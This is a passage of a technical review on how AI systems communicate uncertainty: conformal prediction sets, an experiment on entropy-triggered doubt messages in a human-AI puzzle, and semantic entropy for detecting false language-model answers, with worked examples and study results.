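The usual way to build such lists is conformal prediction. Its common form, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some held-out cases, which have known labels and played no part in the training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the procedure:

1. Score each held-out case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
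2. Choose the coverage, 1 − α, which is the share of sets that should contain the true label. With n held-out cases, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and include each one that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a classifier gave the true labels of nine held-out photographs probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth-highest of these, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest is 0.30, so a prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.50 for cat, 0.35 for dog, 0.10 for fox and 0.05 for rabbit, the prediction set is "cat or dog".

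The true label of the new photograph also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. It is therefore among the lowest eight 80% of the time, and when it is, the set contains the true label. This argument uses only the order of the scores, so the classifier does not have to be calibrated. A poor classifier can reach the same coverage, but its sets will be longer.

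### An average over cases, not a promise about one

The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability is an average over random draws of both the held-out cases and the new case. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the new case in among the held-out ones would make no statistical difference. A hospital that changes its scanner or begins to see different patients may lose the guarantee.

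Even when the guarantee holds, 90% coverage is an average over all patients, and the chance that the list contains the right diagnosis can be much lower for those with a rare disease. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 100 have a rare one. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the patients with the common disease (95%) and 45 of those with the rare one (45%), overall coverage is 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers an ideal expert who always recognises the right label if it is on the list. In this example, such an expert would misdiagnose 55 of the 100 patients with the rare disease if she chose only from the list.

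Without assumptions about how the data arise, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for every individual case. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized". Developers can aim for 90% coverage within groups they specify in advance, but this requires more held-out cases.

Coverage also depends on which held-out cases the developer happens to have. With an 80% target, long-run coverage typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points if the developer has nine cases, and by about 1.3 points with 1,000 cases.

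### Set size and entropy as signals of difficulty

A longer set usually means that the model is less certain, but ranking cases by set size can give a different order from ranking them by entropy. The table applies the threshold from the example to the four label distributions that opened this subject.

| Cat, dog, fox, rabbit | Entropy (bits) | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Cat |
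| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Cat or dog |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | Cat |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | Empty |

The second photograph has a larger set and a higher chance of error than the third, but lower entropy. However, the set is empty for the photograph with the least certain prediction, because no label reaches 0.30. Developers can avoid most empty sets by using a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label downwards. The experiments by Cresswell and by Zhang below used a version of this score called RAPS, which includes a penalty to keep the lists short.

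Set size is also a coarser signal than entropy, and it changes with the coverage the developer chooses. With only two labels, a list of both gives a radiologist no more information than "cancer or no cancer". Shortlists are therefore most useful when there are many labels.

A long list can include labels that an expert would find implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the labels several experts had given each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

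### Lists that vary in length against lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of a list of suggested labels helps people beyond the suggestions themselves. They randomly assigned 450 people, 50 to each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help. The tasks were to name objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to classify a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. People saw no suggestions, the model's three likeliest labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told people what it was. Everyone saw the right answer after each response.

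| Task | Labels | Average conformal set | Model alone | p-value, conformal sets against lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 67.2% | 0.02 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 91.1% | 0.0008 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three on every task. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label. Another 50 people did the emotion task with longer sets (2.77 labels on average) that had the same target coverage. Their accuracy was only 56.9%, because fewer sets had just one label.

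The advantage of conformal sets may come less from conveying uncertainty than from revealing the model's top-ranked label. A set with one label reveals it, but the lists of three did not show which label the model ranked first. Someone who always chose the top-ranked label would have scored 67.2% on the emotion task, eight points more than people scored with conformal sets. People with conformal sets outperformed the model only on the object task. The experiment had no group that saw the top-ranked label with its probability, so it cannot show whether a shortlist is better than the displays in the earlier experiments.

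People without help also did worse on cases with longer sets, so set size identified cases that were hard for both people and the model. Cresswell and colleagues suggest using set size to direct people's attention. They did not test whether entropy would have identified the same cases.

Longer lists can also help some groups less than others. In the randomised trials of *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets raised accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Giving every group the same coverage widened the gap, probably because raising coverage for groups that are harder for the model makes their lists longer. The paper recommends aiming for lists of equal size across groups instead.

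### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared shortlists with probability displays on a much larger set of 1,000 labels. Each of 600 people labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers distorted with heavy blur, frost or snow. The model's training images included no such distortions. People saw no prediction, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. They could search for any other label.

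Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The three averages with predictions were similar, but there were large differences between types of image. The researchers called an image hard if the model gave its true label a low probability.

| Images | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
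| Familiar, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy unfamiliar images, the model's top label was always right, so extra labels could only distract people. On the hard ones, the top label was almost always wrong. The conformal sets still contained the correct label for nine in ten of these images because the sets were so long. The model's top ten labels included it for only 60% of the images with shorter conformal sets and 20% of those with longer ones. The conformal guarantee does not cover distorted images, and Zhang and colleagues found that in other samples of such images, the sets tended to contain the correct label about 80% of the time.

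The last group also shows that set size can be a misleading guide to how hard an image is for people. People without predictions were right about 52.2% of the images with the longest sets, where the model was most uncertain, but only 23.6% of the hard unfamiliar images with shorter sets. On the images with the longest sets, people given some 90 labels to read through did no better than people without help. Each of these groups had only ten images, so a few odd ones could have affected the result.

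### Requiring people to choose from the list

In both experiments, people could ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a stricter system that accepts only answers from the list. They also tested a lenient version, in which people could choose "Other" and then pick any label. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 of the noisy photographs described in the previous section, each with 16 possible labels. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

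The strict version, which requires people to choose from the list, gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive coverage level. This requirement rules out every wrong label that isn't on the list, but it also rules out the right label when the list omits it. Suppose a person alone would label 76 of 100 photographs correctly, and the lists contain the right label for 95. If she would have been right about three of the other five, the strict system turns those three into errors. Alone, she would have got 22 of the 95 wrong. If the lists lead her to the right label for 12 of those, she ends with 76 − 3 + 12 = 85 right answers.

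An "Other" option could save the three answers if people knew when to use it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that in the lenient version, the share of cases people got right when the list omitted the true label was smaller than the share they got wrong when the list included it. This only partly explains the strict version's advantage, because some of those errors were wrong choices from the list, which people can also make in the strict version.

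If a person must choose from the list and it has only one label, the machine has in effect decided the case. A doctor who knows a decisive fact that the model lacks could then recognize the right diagnosis but be unable to enter it. If the list is empty, the person can choose from all the labels.

The best coverage level for such a system is the one at which people make the fewest mistakes, which need not be 90% or 95%. To find it quickly, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the right label from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. Each answer then gives information about many coverage levels. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual answer, but on average people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images.

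Later work tries to limit the harm from missing labels. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, cap how often the system causes a person to fail when they would have succeeded alone. They found that lowering the cap can reduce overall accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set of labels first. The AI then removes unlikely labels and adds ones the person missed, with a limit on how often it may remove a correct label that the person had included.

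### Why a list can be less useful than probabilities

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. Suppose a doctor assessing photographs online gets the list "harmless rash or melanoma" for two patients, and the model's calibrated probability of melanoma is 3% for the first and 40% for the second. Sending a patient home has a loss of 100 if they have melanoma and 0 if they have a rash, while referring anyone to a specialist has a loss of 5. The expected loss from sending the patient home is therefore 3 for the first and 40 for the second. The doctor should refer only the second patient, but can't tell this from the list because it is the same for both.

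Her decision will depend on how she reads the list. If she treats both labels as equally likely, she will refer both patients. If she relies on her experience that melanoma is rare, she may send both home. Hullman and colleagues argue that for someone who wants the lowest average loss, the list and its coverage do not determine a single best way to choose.

Their objection is weaker when people would misuse probabilities or have useful knowledge of their own, and a shortlist saves effort when there are 1,000 labels. But Hullman and colleagues also note that the measured advantages of conformal sets over simpler displays are small, usually a few percentage points.

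### Building sets around losses

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), which appeared a month before the criticism, partly answers it. The paper proves that a sufficiently cautious person who knows only the set and its coverage should choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed labels is least bad. Following this rule, the doctor would refer both patients. The paper also designs sets to give such a person the best results while keeping the required coverage.

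This rule limits the loss whenever the true label is on the list. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) expresses the limit as the largest loss the chosen action could have for any listed label. With 90% coverage, the actual loss stays within this limit at least 90% of the time on average, but it can be much larger in the remaining cases.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) accounts for those remaining cases by minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage allows. Suppose every patient gets the list "rash or eczema" with 90% coverage. The cautious rule sends everyone home because both listed conditions are harmless. But if all the unlisted conditions were melanoma, sending everyone home would have an expected loss of 10% of 100, or 10. Referring everyone has a loss of 5, so it is the better choice.

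Treatment decisions add another difficulty because the outcome depends on the treatment chosen. A patient may recover with one drug and not with another, but the records show only what happened with the drug the patient took. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to these decisions.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues for directly controlling the effect of prediction errors on decisions, rather than focusing on the set of labels. It agrees with Hullman and colleagues that conformal methods have had less practical impact than their theoretical progress might suggest, and says this is because people almost never want predictions for their own sake.

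The most serious errors are the hardest to control because the cases where they can happen are often rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) designs label sets and recommended actions around severe errors in medical imaging, and checks whether the data support a stated limit on those errors. The overall evidence supported a 5% limit in two of three settings, COVID-19 scans and skin lesions, but did not support a 1% limit in any of them. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 relevant cases with no errors, and more if several claims have to hold at once. The datasets had too few severe cases to meet the paper's standard for a 1% limit, even if the system had made no errors.

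## A shared puzzle: an AI that voices doubt when its entropy is high

A shortlist conveys some uncertainty in every case, but an AI can also give a single answer and voice doubt only when its entropy is high. The legal analysis above favours this kind of uncertainty flag for lenders and judges. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) ran the most direct test of such a warning in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They turned the entropy of an AI's stated beliefs into a message and measured whether it helped people notice the AI's mistakes.

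### A pattern and 24 pieces

In the puzzle, a person sees a pattern of four pieces and describes it in writing to an AI, which must rebuild it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. The AI cannot see the pattern, and the person cannot see the AI's pieces. If the person asks for the pink spiral and the AI has two, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, only the AI can notice that the request is ambiguous.

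The researchers used recordings from their earlier study, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which 40 people solved such puzzles live with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Pairs made more mistakes when the person giving instructions could not see the board. These pairs also asked fewer questions and corrected each other less often, although the researchers had expected them to do more of both to compensate. The AI often described its chosen piece vaguely or repeated the person's own words, so its messages could sound the same whether its move was right or wrong.

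### Asking the model for its probabilities

A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. GPT-4.1 identified its chosen piece by number, so the researchers could see the probability the model had given that number. Across 554 placements, these raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right.

The researchers therefore also asked the model directly for its probabilities. In a separate request that did not influence the move, they gave it the same conversation and images it had before the move and asked for a probability for each of the 24 pieces. Poelitz and colleagues call the result a belief distribution. Its entropy can range from 0 to 3.18 nats, the natural logarithm of 24. For comparison, they also rescaled the raw probabilities with a single constant fitted on separate data.

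| Signal | Average confidence | Calibration gap | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Rescaled token probability | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Belief distribution | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Confidence here is the probability the AI gave the piece it placed. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy among placements with similar confidence, so lower is better, as it is for the Brier score.

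Poelitz and colleagues say that the belief distribution separates right placements from wrong ones better than the raw probabilities do, but the difference in AUROC is only 0.003, which is far from significant. The belief distribution is much better calibrated than the raw probabilities, but its Brier score of 0.253 is still slightly worse than the 0.249 that stating 53% for every placement would have earned. Its practical advantage is that developers can also request it from models that don't reveal their token probabilities, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in this study.

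### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

To find out what makes the entropy rise, the researchers replayed recorded turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. They first made the instructions progressively vaguer, from giving the piece's number, colour and pattern to saying only "Place the next piece." As they did, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. The two newer models also became much more likely to place nothing.

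Entropy therefore moved in the right direction, but it started too high. An entropy of 1.29 nats is equivalent to a choice among 3.6 equally likely pieces, even though the instruction gave the piece's number and no placement was wrong.

Next, the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces. The error rate rose from 19% when the intended piece was the only one of its kind to 50% when they added five look-alikes, yet entropy hardly rose. With images, each of the two steps from distinct pieces to look-alikes added about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 nats for each step towards vaguer instructions.

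Entropy stayed almost the same because most of the probability moved to a wrong piece instead of spreading over several. Suppose a model gives the intended piece a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, for an entropy of 0.94 nats. If a look-alike gets the 0.7 instead and the intended piece gets only 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94 nats, but the model will place the wrong piece. If the model had divided the probability equally among the intended piece and five look-alikes, the entropy would have been 1.79 nats, which could have triggered a warning.

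In the experiment with images, replacing the distinct pieces with look-alikes changed the model's most probable piece in 38% of turns. The new most probable piece was a look-alike in 79% of these changes, compared with 15% expected by chance. The highest probability fell by only 0.07 when the most probable piece changed and by 0.06 when it did not, so the model gave the wrong piece about as much probability as it had given the right one.

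Errors in reading the images cannot be the whole explanation, because look-alikes reduced accuracy even more when the researchers replaced the images with written lists of the pieces. The lists raised GPT-5's overall accuracy from 58% to 72%, but its entropy also rose slightly.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an independent experiment. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, they asked models which of three grids of coloured squares a person had described. As the grids became more alike, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 88% to 66%, while its average top probability fell only from 88% to 80%.

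However, *VLM-UQBench* (2026) found that uncertainty does rise when a question fits two objects with different answers, such as a question about the shape of "the metal object" in a picture of a metal cube and a metal sphere. It measured uncertainty as the variation among a model's repeated answers to the same question, and part of the rise came from answers that named both objects. Repeated answers may therefore reveal some ambiguities that a stated belief distribution does not.

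### Few questions and a weak signal of error

The models rarely voiced doubt without being prompted. With images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked on 22% of turns where the recorded AI had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% where it had chosen the right one, but this difference almost disappeared with written lists.

AI models show the same reluctance in other tasks. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, found that agents based on Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to commit to a first guess when the user hadn't fully stated the goal, even though they could ask. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect ambiguous questions about images, then adjusted the models' internal activity. This raised the average share of questions that models handled appropriately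 from 59% to 77%.

If models don't ask, a developer could add doubt automatically whenever entropy is high. But entropy separated wrong placements from right ones only weakly. With images, the AUROC was 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5. A rule that flagged placements whenever entropy was above its median would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong placements and 41% to 46% of right ones. It would have classified 55% to 62% of placements correctly. For comparison, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people could do worse with an automated aid than without one once the aid's reliability fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

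Entropy may also have been the wrong summary of the belief distribution because it does not always track the chance of error, as with the cat photographs. For GPT-4.1, the probability of the placed piece had an AUROC of 0.65 and entropy had one of 0.55, but the two figures come from different runs.

### Five versions of the same moves

In the human study, 210 people in the UK read recorded conversations up to a move by the AI. They saw the target pattern and imagined being the person giving instructions. For each move, they estimated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece and rated how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

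The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, with 41 to 43 people in each. The moves were the same across conditions, and only the AI's message or the visibility of its board differed. All the moves came from the first two puzzles of sessions with a hidden board, where the AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

| Condition | What people saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | Right decisions per 100 moves |
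|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 42 |
| Description | The message and a precise description of the placed piece | 57% | 79% | 56 |
| Doubt placed using the true answers | The description, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 67 |
| Doubt triggered by entropy | The description, with doubt added when entropy was above 1.34 nats | 50% | 60% | 54 |
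| Visible board | The original message and the AI's board | 30% | 65% | 68 |

The last column uses the two acceptance rates to calculate the number of right decisions in 100 moves, 36 of which are correct. A right decision is accepting a correct move or questioning a wrong one. Someone who questioned every move would have scored 64, and only the visible board and the doubt based on the true answers did better.

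With the default message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. The precise description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of correct moves almost unchanged. The description gave no indication of uncertainty, but people knew which piece they wanted, so they could compare it with the one the AI described.

Doubt based on the true answers lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). People in this condition judged moves about as well as those who could see the board. However, the researchers added doubt to 36 wrong moves and no correct ones. No real system has the true answers, so the result shows what almost ideal warnings might achieve.

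The conversations that led to better decisions were less pleasant to follow. On a five-point scale, people rated the interaction's smoothness 4.1 with the default message and 3.0 with the visible board. A developer who relied on user satisfaction might therefore choose the version in which people noticed the fewest mistakes.

### False alarms and missed errors

For the entropy-triggered condition, the researchers chose a threshold of 1.34 nats because the AI would then voice doubt on 51% of the original turns, close to the 52% on which it had been wrong. But matching these rates doesn't ensure that the AI voices doubt on the turns where it is wrong. The threshold was also only slightly above the 1.29 nats reported for instructions that gave the piece's number.

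The system voiced doubt about 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. About 64% of the moves in the study were wrong, so a random choice of 42 would have included about 27 errors. The system flagged only about two more by using entropy.

The next table compares acceptance of the same moves by people who saw only the description and people who also saw the entropy-triggered doubt.

| AI's move | Doubt voiced | Accepted with description only | Accepted with entropy-triggered doubt |
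|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes (caught error) | 57% | 41% |
| Correct | Yes (false alarm) | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong | No (missed error) | 56% | 62% |
| Correct | No | 69% | 72% |

When the AI voiced doubt, acceptance fell more than twice as much for correct moves as for wrong ones. People had recognised most of these correct moves from the description alone, and the warning seems to have led many of them to abandon a good judgment. But the AI voiced doubt about only 13 correct moves, and the researchers did not separately test whether the drop for these moves was statistically significant.

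People also accepted slightly more wrong moves when the AI voiced no doubt about them. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which studied warnings on misleading texts, describes an "implied truth effect", in which people assume that content without a warning is more accurate than it is. The puzzle results support this only weakly, because the increase was just six points, and in the condition that used the true answers, acceptance of wrong moves without a warning fell from 51% to 37%.

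### Whether the warning did more harm than good

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that doubt triggered by the model's own entropy can do more harm than good. The fairest comparison is between the description alone and the description with doubt added. With doubt added, acceptance fell by 7 points for wrong moves and 18 points for correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told correct moves from wrong ones, shrank by about 11 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

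The experiment therefore shows no benefit from entropy-triggered doubt, but it doesn't establish harm. With 42 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. There is stronger evidence that entropy-triggered doubt did worse than doubt based on the true answers, since the gap between the acceptance rates was significantly smaller, by 27 points.

Even if the observed differences were real, their importance would depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. In 100 moves like those in the study, entropy-triggered doubt would prevent about 4.4 wrong acceptances and cause about 6.7 needless objections. The doubt would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong piece were more than one and a half times as bad as questioning a right one. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* makes a similar argument for systems that check pills, where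 a false alarm is a minor disruption but a missed error can result in a patient getting the wrong medicine.

The balance would be much worse for a more accurate AI. If 90 of 100 moves were correct and people reacted the same way, the warnings would prevent about 0.7 wrong acceptances and cause about 17 needless objections.

A more basic limitation is that the belief distribution didn't help predict errors on the moves in the study. The probability of the placed piece had an AUROC of 0.65 over all 554 placements, but 0.5, or chance level, on the study's turns. The participants were in effect responding to doubt placed almost at random. Their reactions show that people lower their trust when an AI voices doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified, but not how people would respond to an entropy signal that distinguishes errors from correct moves well, such as one with an AUROC of 0.8.

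### Finding a better trigger

Poelitz and colleagues suggest using more than entropy to decide when the AI should voice doubt. Other signals could include the gap in probability between the two most likely pieces, the vagueness of the instruction and the number of similar pieces on the board. The last is especially promising because look-alike pieces caused errors that entropy missed. A program that checked how many pieces fit the instruction could detect six matching spirals even if the model gave one of them a high probability.

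A developer could also train a separate program, called a classifier, to predict whether an answer is correct. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four small language models answering factual and medical questions. Some wrong answers had almost no entropy, a failure the paper calls "confidently wrong". Combining entropy with a classifier generally identified errors better than entropy alone, but it required examples with known answers. The benefit was least reliable on the hardest set of medical questions, where the models were often wrong and the classifier was harder to calibrate.

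The choice of trigger also affects how useful a warning is to the people who see it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a 2023 experiment with 30 programmers, highlighting the parts of AI-written code with the lowest token probabilities was no better than highlighting nothing. When the highlights instead marked the parts a model predicted they would need to edit, programmers found them more useful and were more likely to edit those parts. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) suggests that one reason is the heavy overlap in entropy between programs that work and programs that fail.

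### What a live test could change

The participants judged recordings, so their responses had no effect on the AI. In a live puzzle, a false alarm might add only one message, while a justified warning could lead the person to give a clearer description and the AI to choose the right piece. The study measured whether people intended to step in, but not whether stepping in would have solved more puzzles.

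Human intervention does not always help. Ali and colleagues had a person answer all 116 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about the coloured grids. Only 42% of the questions were relevant to the task. After the model received the answers, its accuracy on these items fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose. In the original live puzzles, GPT-4.1 also sometimes failed to carry a correction over to the next puzzle.

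A live conversation might also affect how people judge the AI. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments persuaded people more than false ones only when people discussed them with the AI and were already confident of the right answer. When people saw only fixed hints, false arguments were just as persuasive. People's reactions to a recorded message may therefore poorly predict how they react when they can question the AI.

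Over many puzzles, people might learn to ignore the AI's doubts if these turn out to be unjustified. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, though other studies found little difference. People could learn to discount the AI's doubts only if they found out which moves had been correct, and with the board hidden they might never find out.

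## Language-model answers: entropy over meanings and uncertainty shown in text

In the shared puzzle, the AI had to choose one of 24 numbered pieces, so the researchers could ask it for a probability for each piece. Most questions people ask a language model have no list of possible answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of one wording, but many wordings can express the same answer. If a model is equally likely to write "Canberra" and "It met in Canberra", the probability is split between two texts that state the same fact. This split would raise an entropy calculated over texts, wrongly suggesting that the model doubts the answer.

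Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy as a solution in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The measure uses a distribution over meanings instead of wordings.

### Ten answers, three meanings

*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false answers, describes the calculation:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling so that its answers can vary.
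2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too.
3. Treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, and calculate the entropy of these shares.

Suppose someone asks a language model where Australia's federal parliament met in 1920. Ten sampled answers are all worded differently, but six give Canberra, three give Melbourne and one gives Sydney. These shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, equivalent to about 2.5 equally likely answers. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, even if all ten answers gave the same city.

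The warning would be useful here because the most common answer is wrong. Parliament met in Melbourne until 1927.

The entropy depends on how the system groups the answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another comparison of detection methods, uses a separate language model to judge entailment and groups two answers only if each entails the other. If one of the three Melbourne answers also named the building, it would entail the other two, but they would not entail it. A strict judge would put it in its own group, raising the entropy to 1.57 bits even though the city was no less certain. *OpenHalDet* also uses a variant that adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group instead of counting the texts.

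Ten samples can also miss a plausible answer. A meaning with a 10% probability is missing from about 35% of sets of ten. Generating more samples reduces this problem but takes more computation.

### When the model repeats one mistake

If all ten answers had named Canberra, the semantic entropy would have been zero, as it would for ten correct answers. Low semantic entropy shows only that the model answers consistently, so *HalluScan* goes too far in treating it as a sign that an answer has a factual basis.

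*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Confabulations vary from one sample to the next, as when a model names three different cities when asked the same question repeatedly.

Language models often repeat the same error across samples. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on seven tasks with four language models, sampling ten answers to most questions. Among the questions that the models answered wrongly, the share for which all the samples fell into one group, giving a semantic entropy of zero, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. The team works at the bank BNY, where missed errors can harm customers and false alarms use up reviewers' time.

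The table shows how well three signals separated GPT-5.4's right answers from its wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4 was the newest model tested. The graded score uses the similarity between answers without sorting them into groups, and the token score combines the model's token probabilities across all samples.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
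|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions about regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the seven tasks. However, Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, without testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ in only one number can look almost identical by that measure. The graded score used the same similarities and did far better on the financial summaries and the cheques, so GPT-5.4's answers to these tasks must have differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded. An entailment test might have kept some of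 those differences.

The graded score was not reliable either. On the financial summaries, it reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4 but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for the older GPT-4.1-mini.

Token probabilities can help when all the samples agree, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer with fairly low probabilities. In these cases, the typical wrong answer had a higher token score (more uncertainty) than the typical right one on six of the seven tasks. But depending on the task, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers had less uncertainty than the median right answer. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. One type of classifier did best in nearly half of the combinations of task and model, but training it requires examples with known answers. No method was best everywhere, and with 200 or fewer questions per task, many of the differences between methods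 could be due to chance.

Long answers make repeated errors more likely, because a model builds each sentence on the ones before it. Once it has written that parliament met in Canberra in 1920, it may go on to describe the building there, and every sample of that next sentence will place parliament in Canberra. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this effect in long answers from four small Qwen3 models, checking individual claims against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 compared with 2,858).

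A false claim was 1.08 times as likely after another false claim as after a true one in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures may not hold for the leading models, which are far larger. The entropy comparison also covers only false claims. If true claims late in an answer have lower entropy too, semantic entropy might separate true claims from false ones about as well as before.

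### Marking words, steps or whole answers

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. They asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants saw a written answer from GPT-4o-mini to each question, and four of the eight were right. They could also follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

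The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions. The first showed no uncertainty. The second shaded individual words in red according to their token probabilities. The third broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with the model's self-reported uncertainty score. The fourth showed one self-reported score for the whole answer as a red bar. None of the versions used semantic entropy.

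| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
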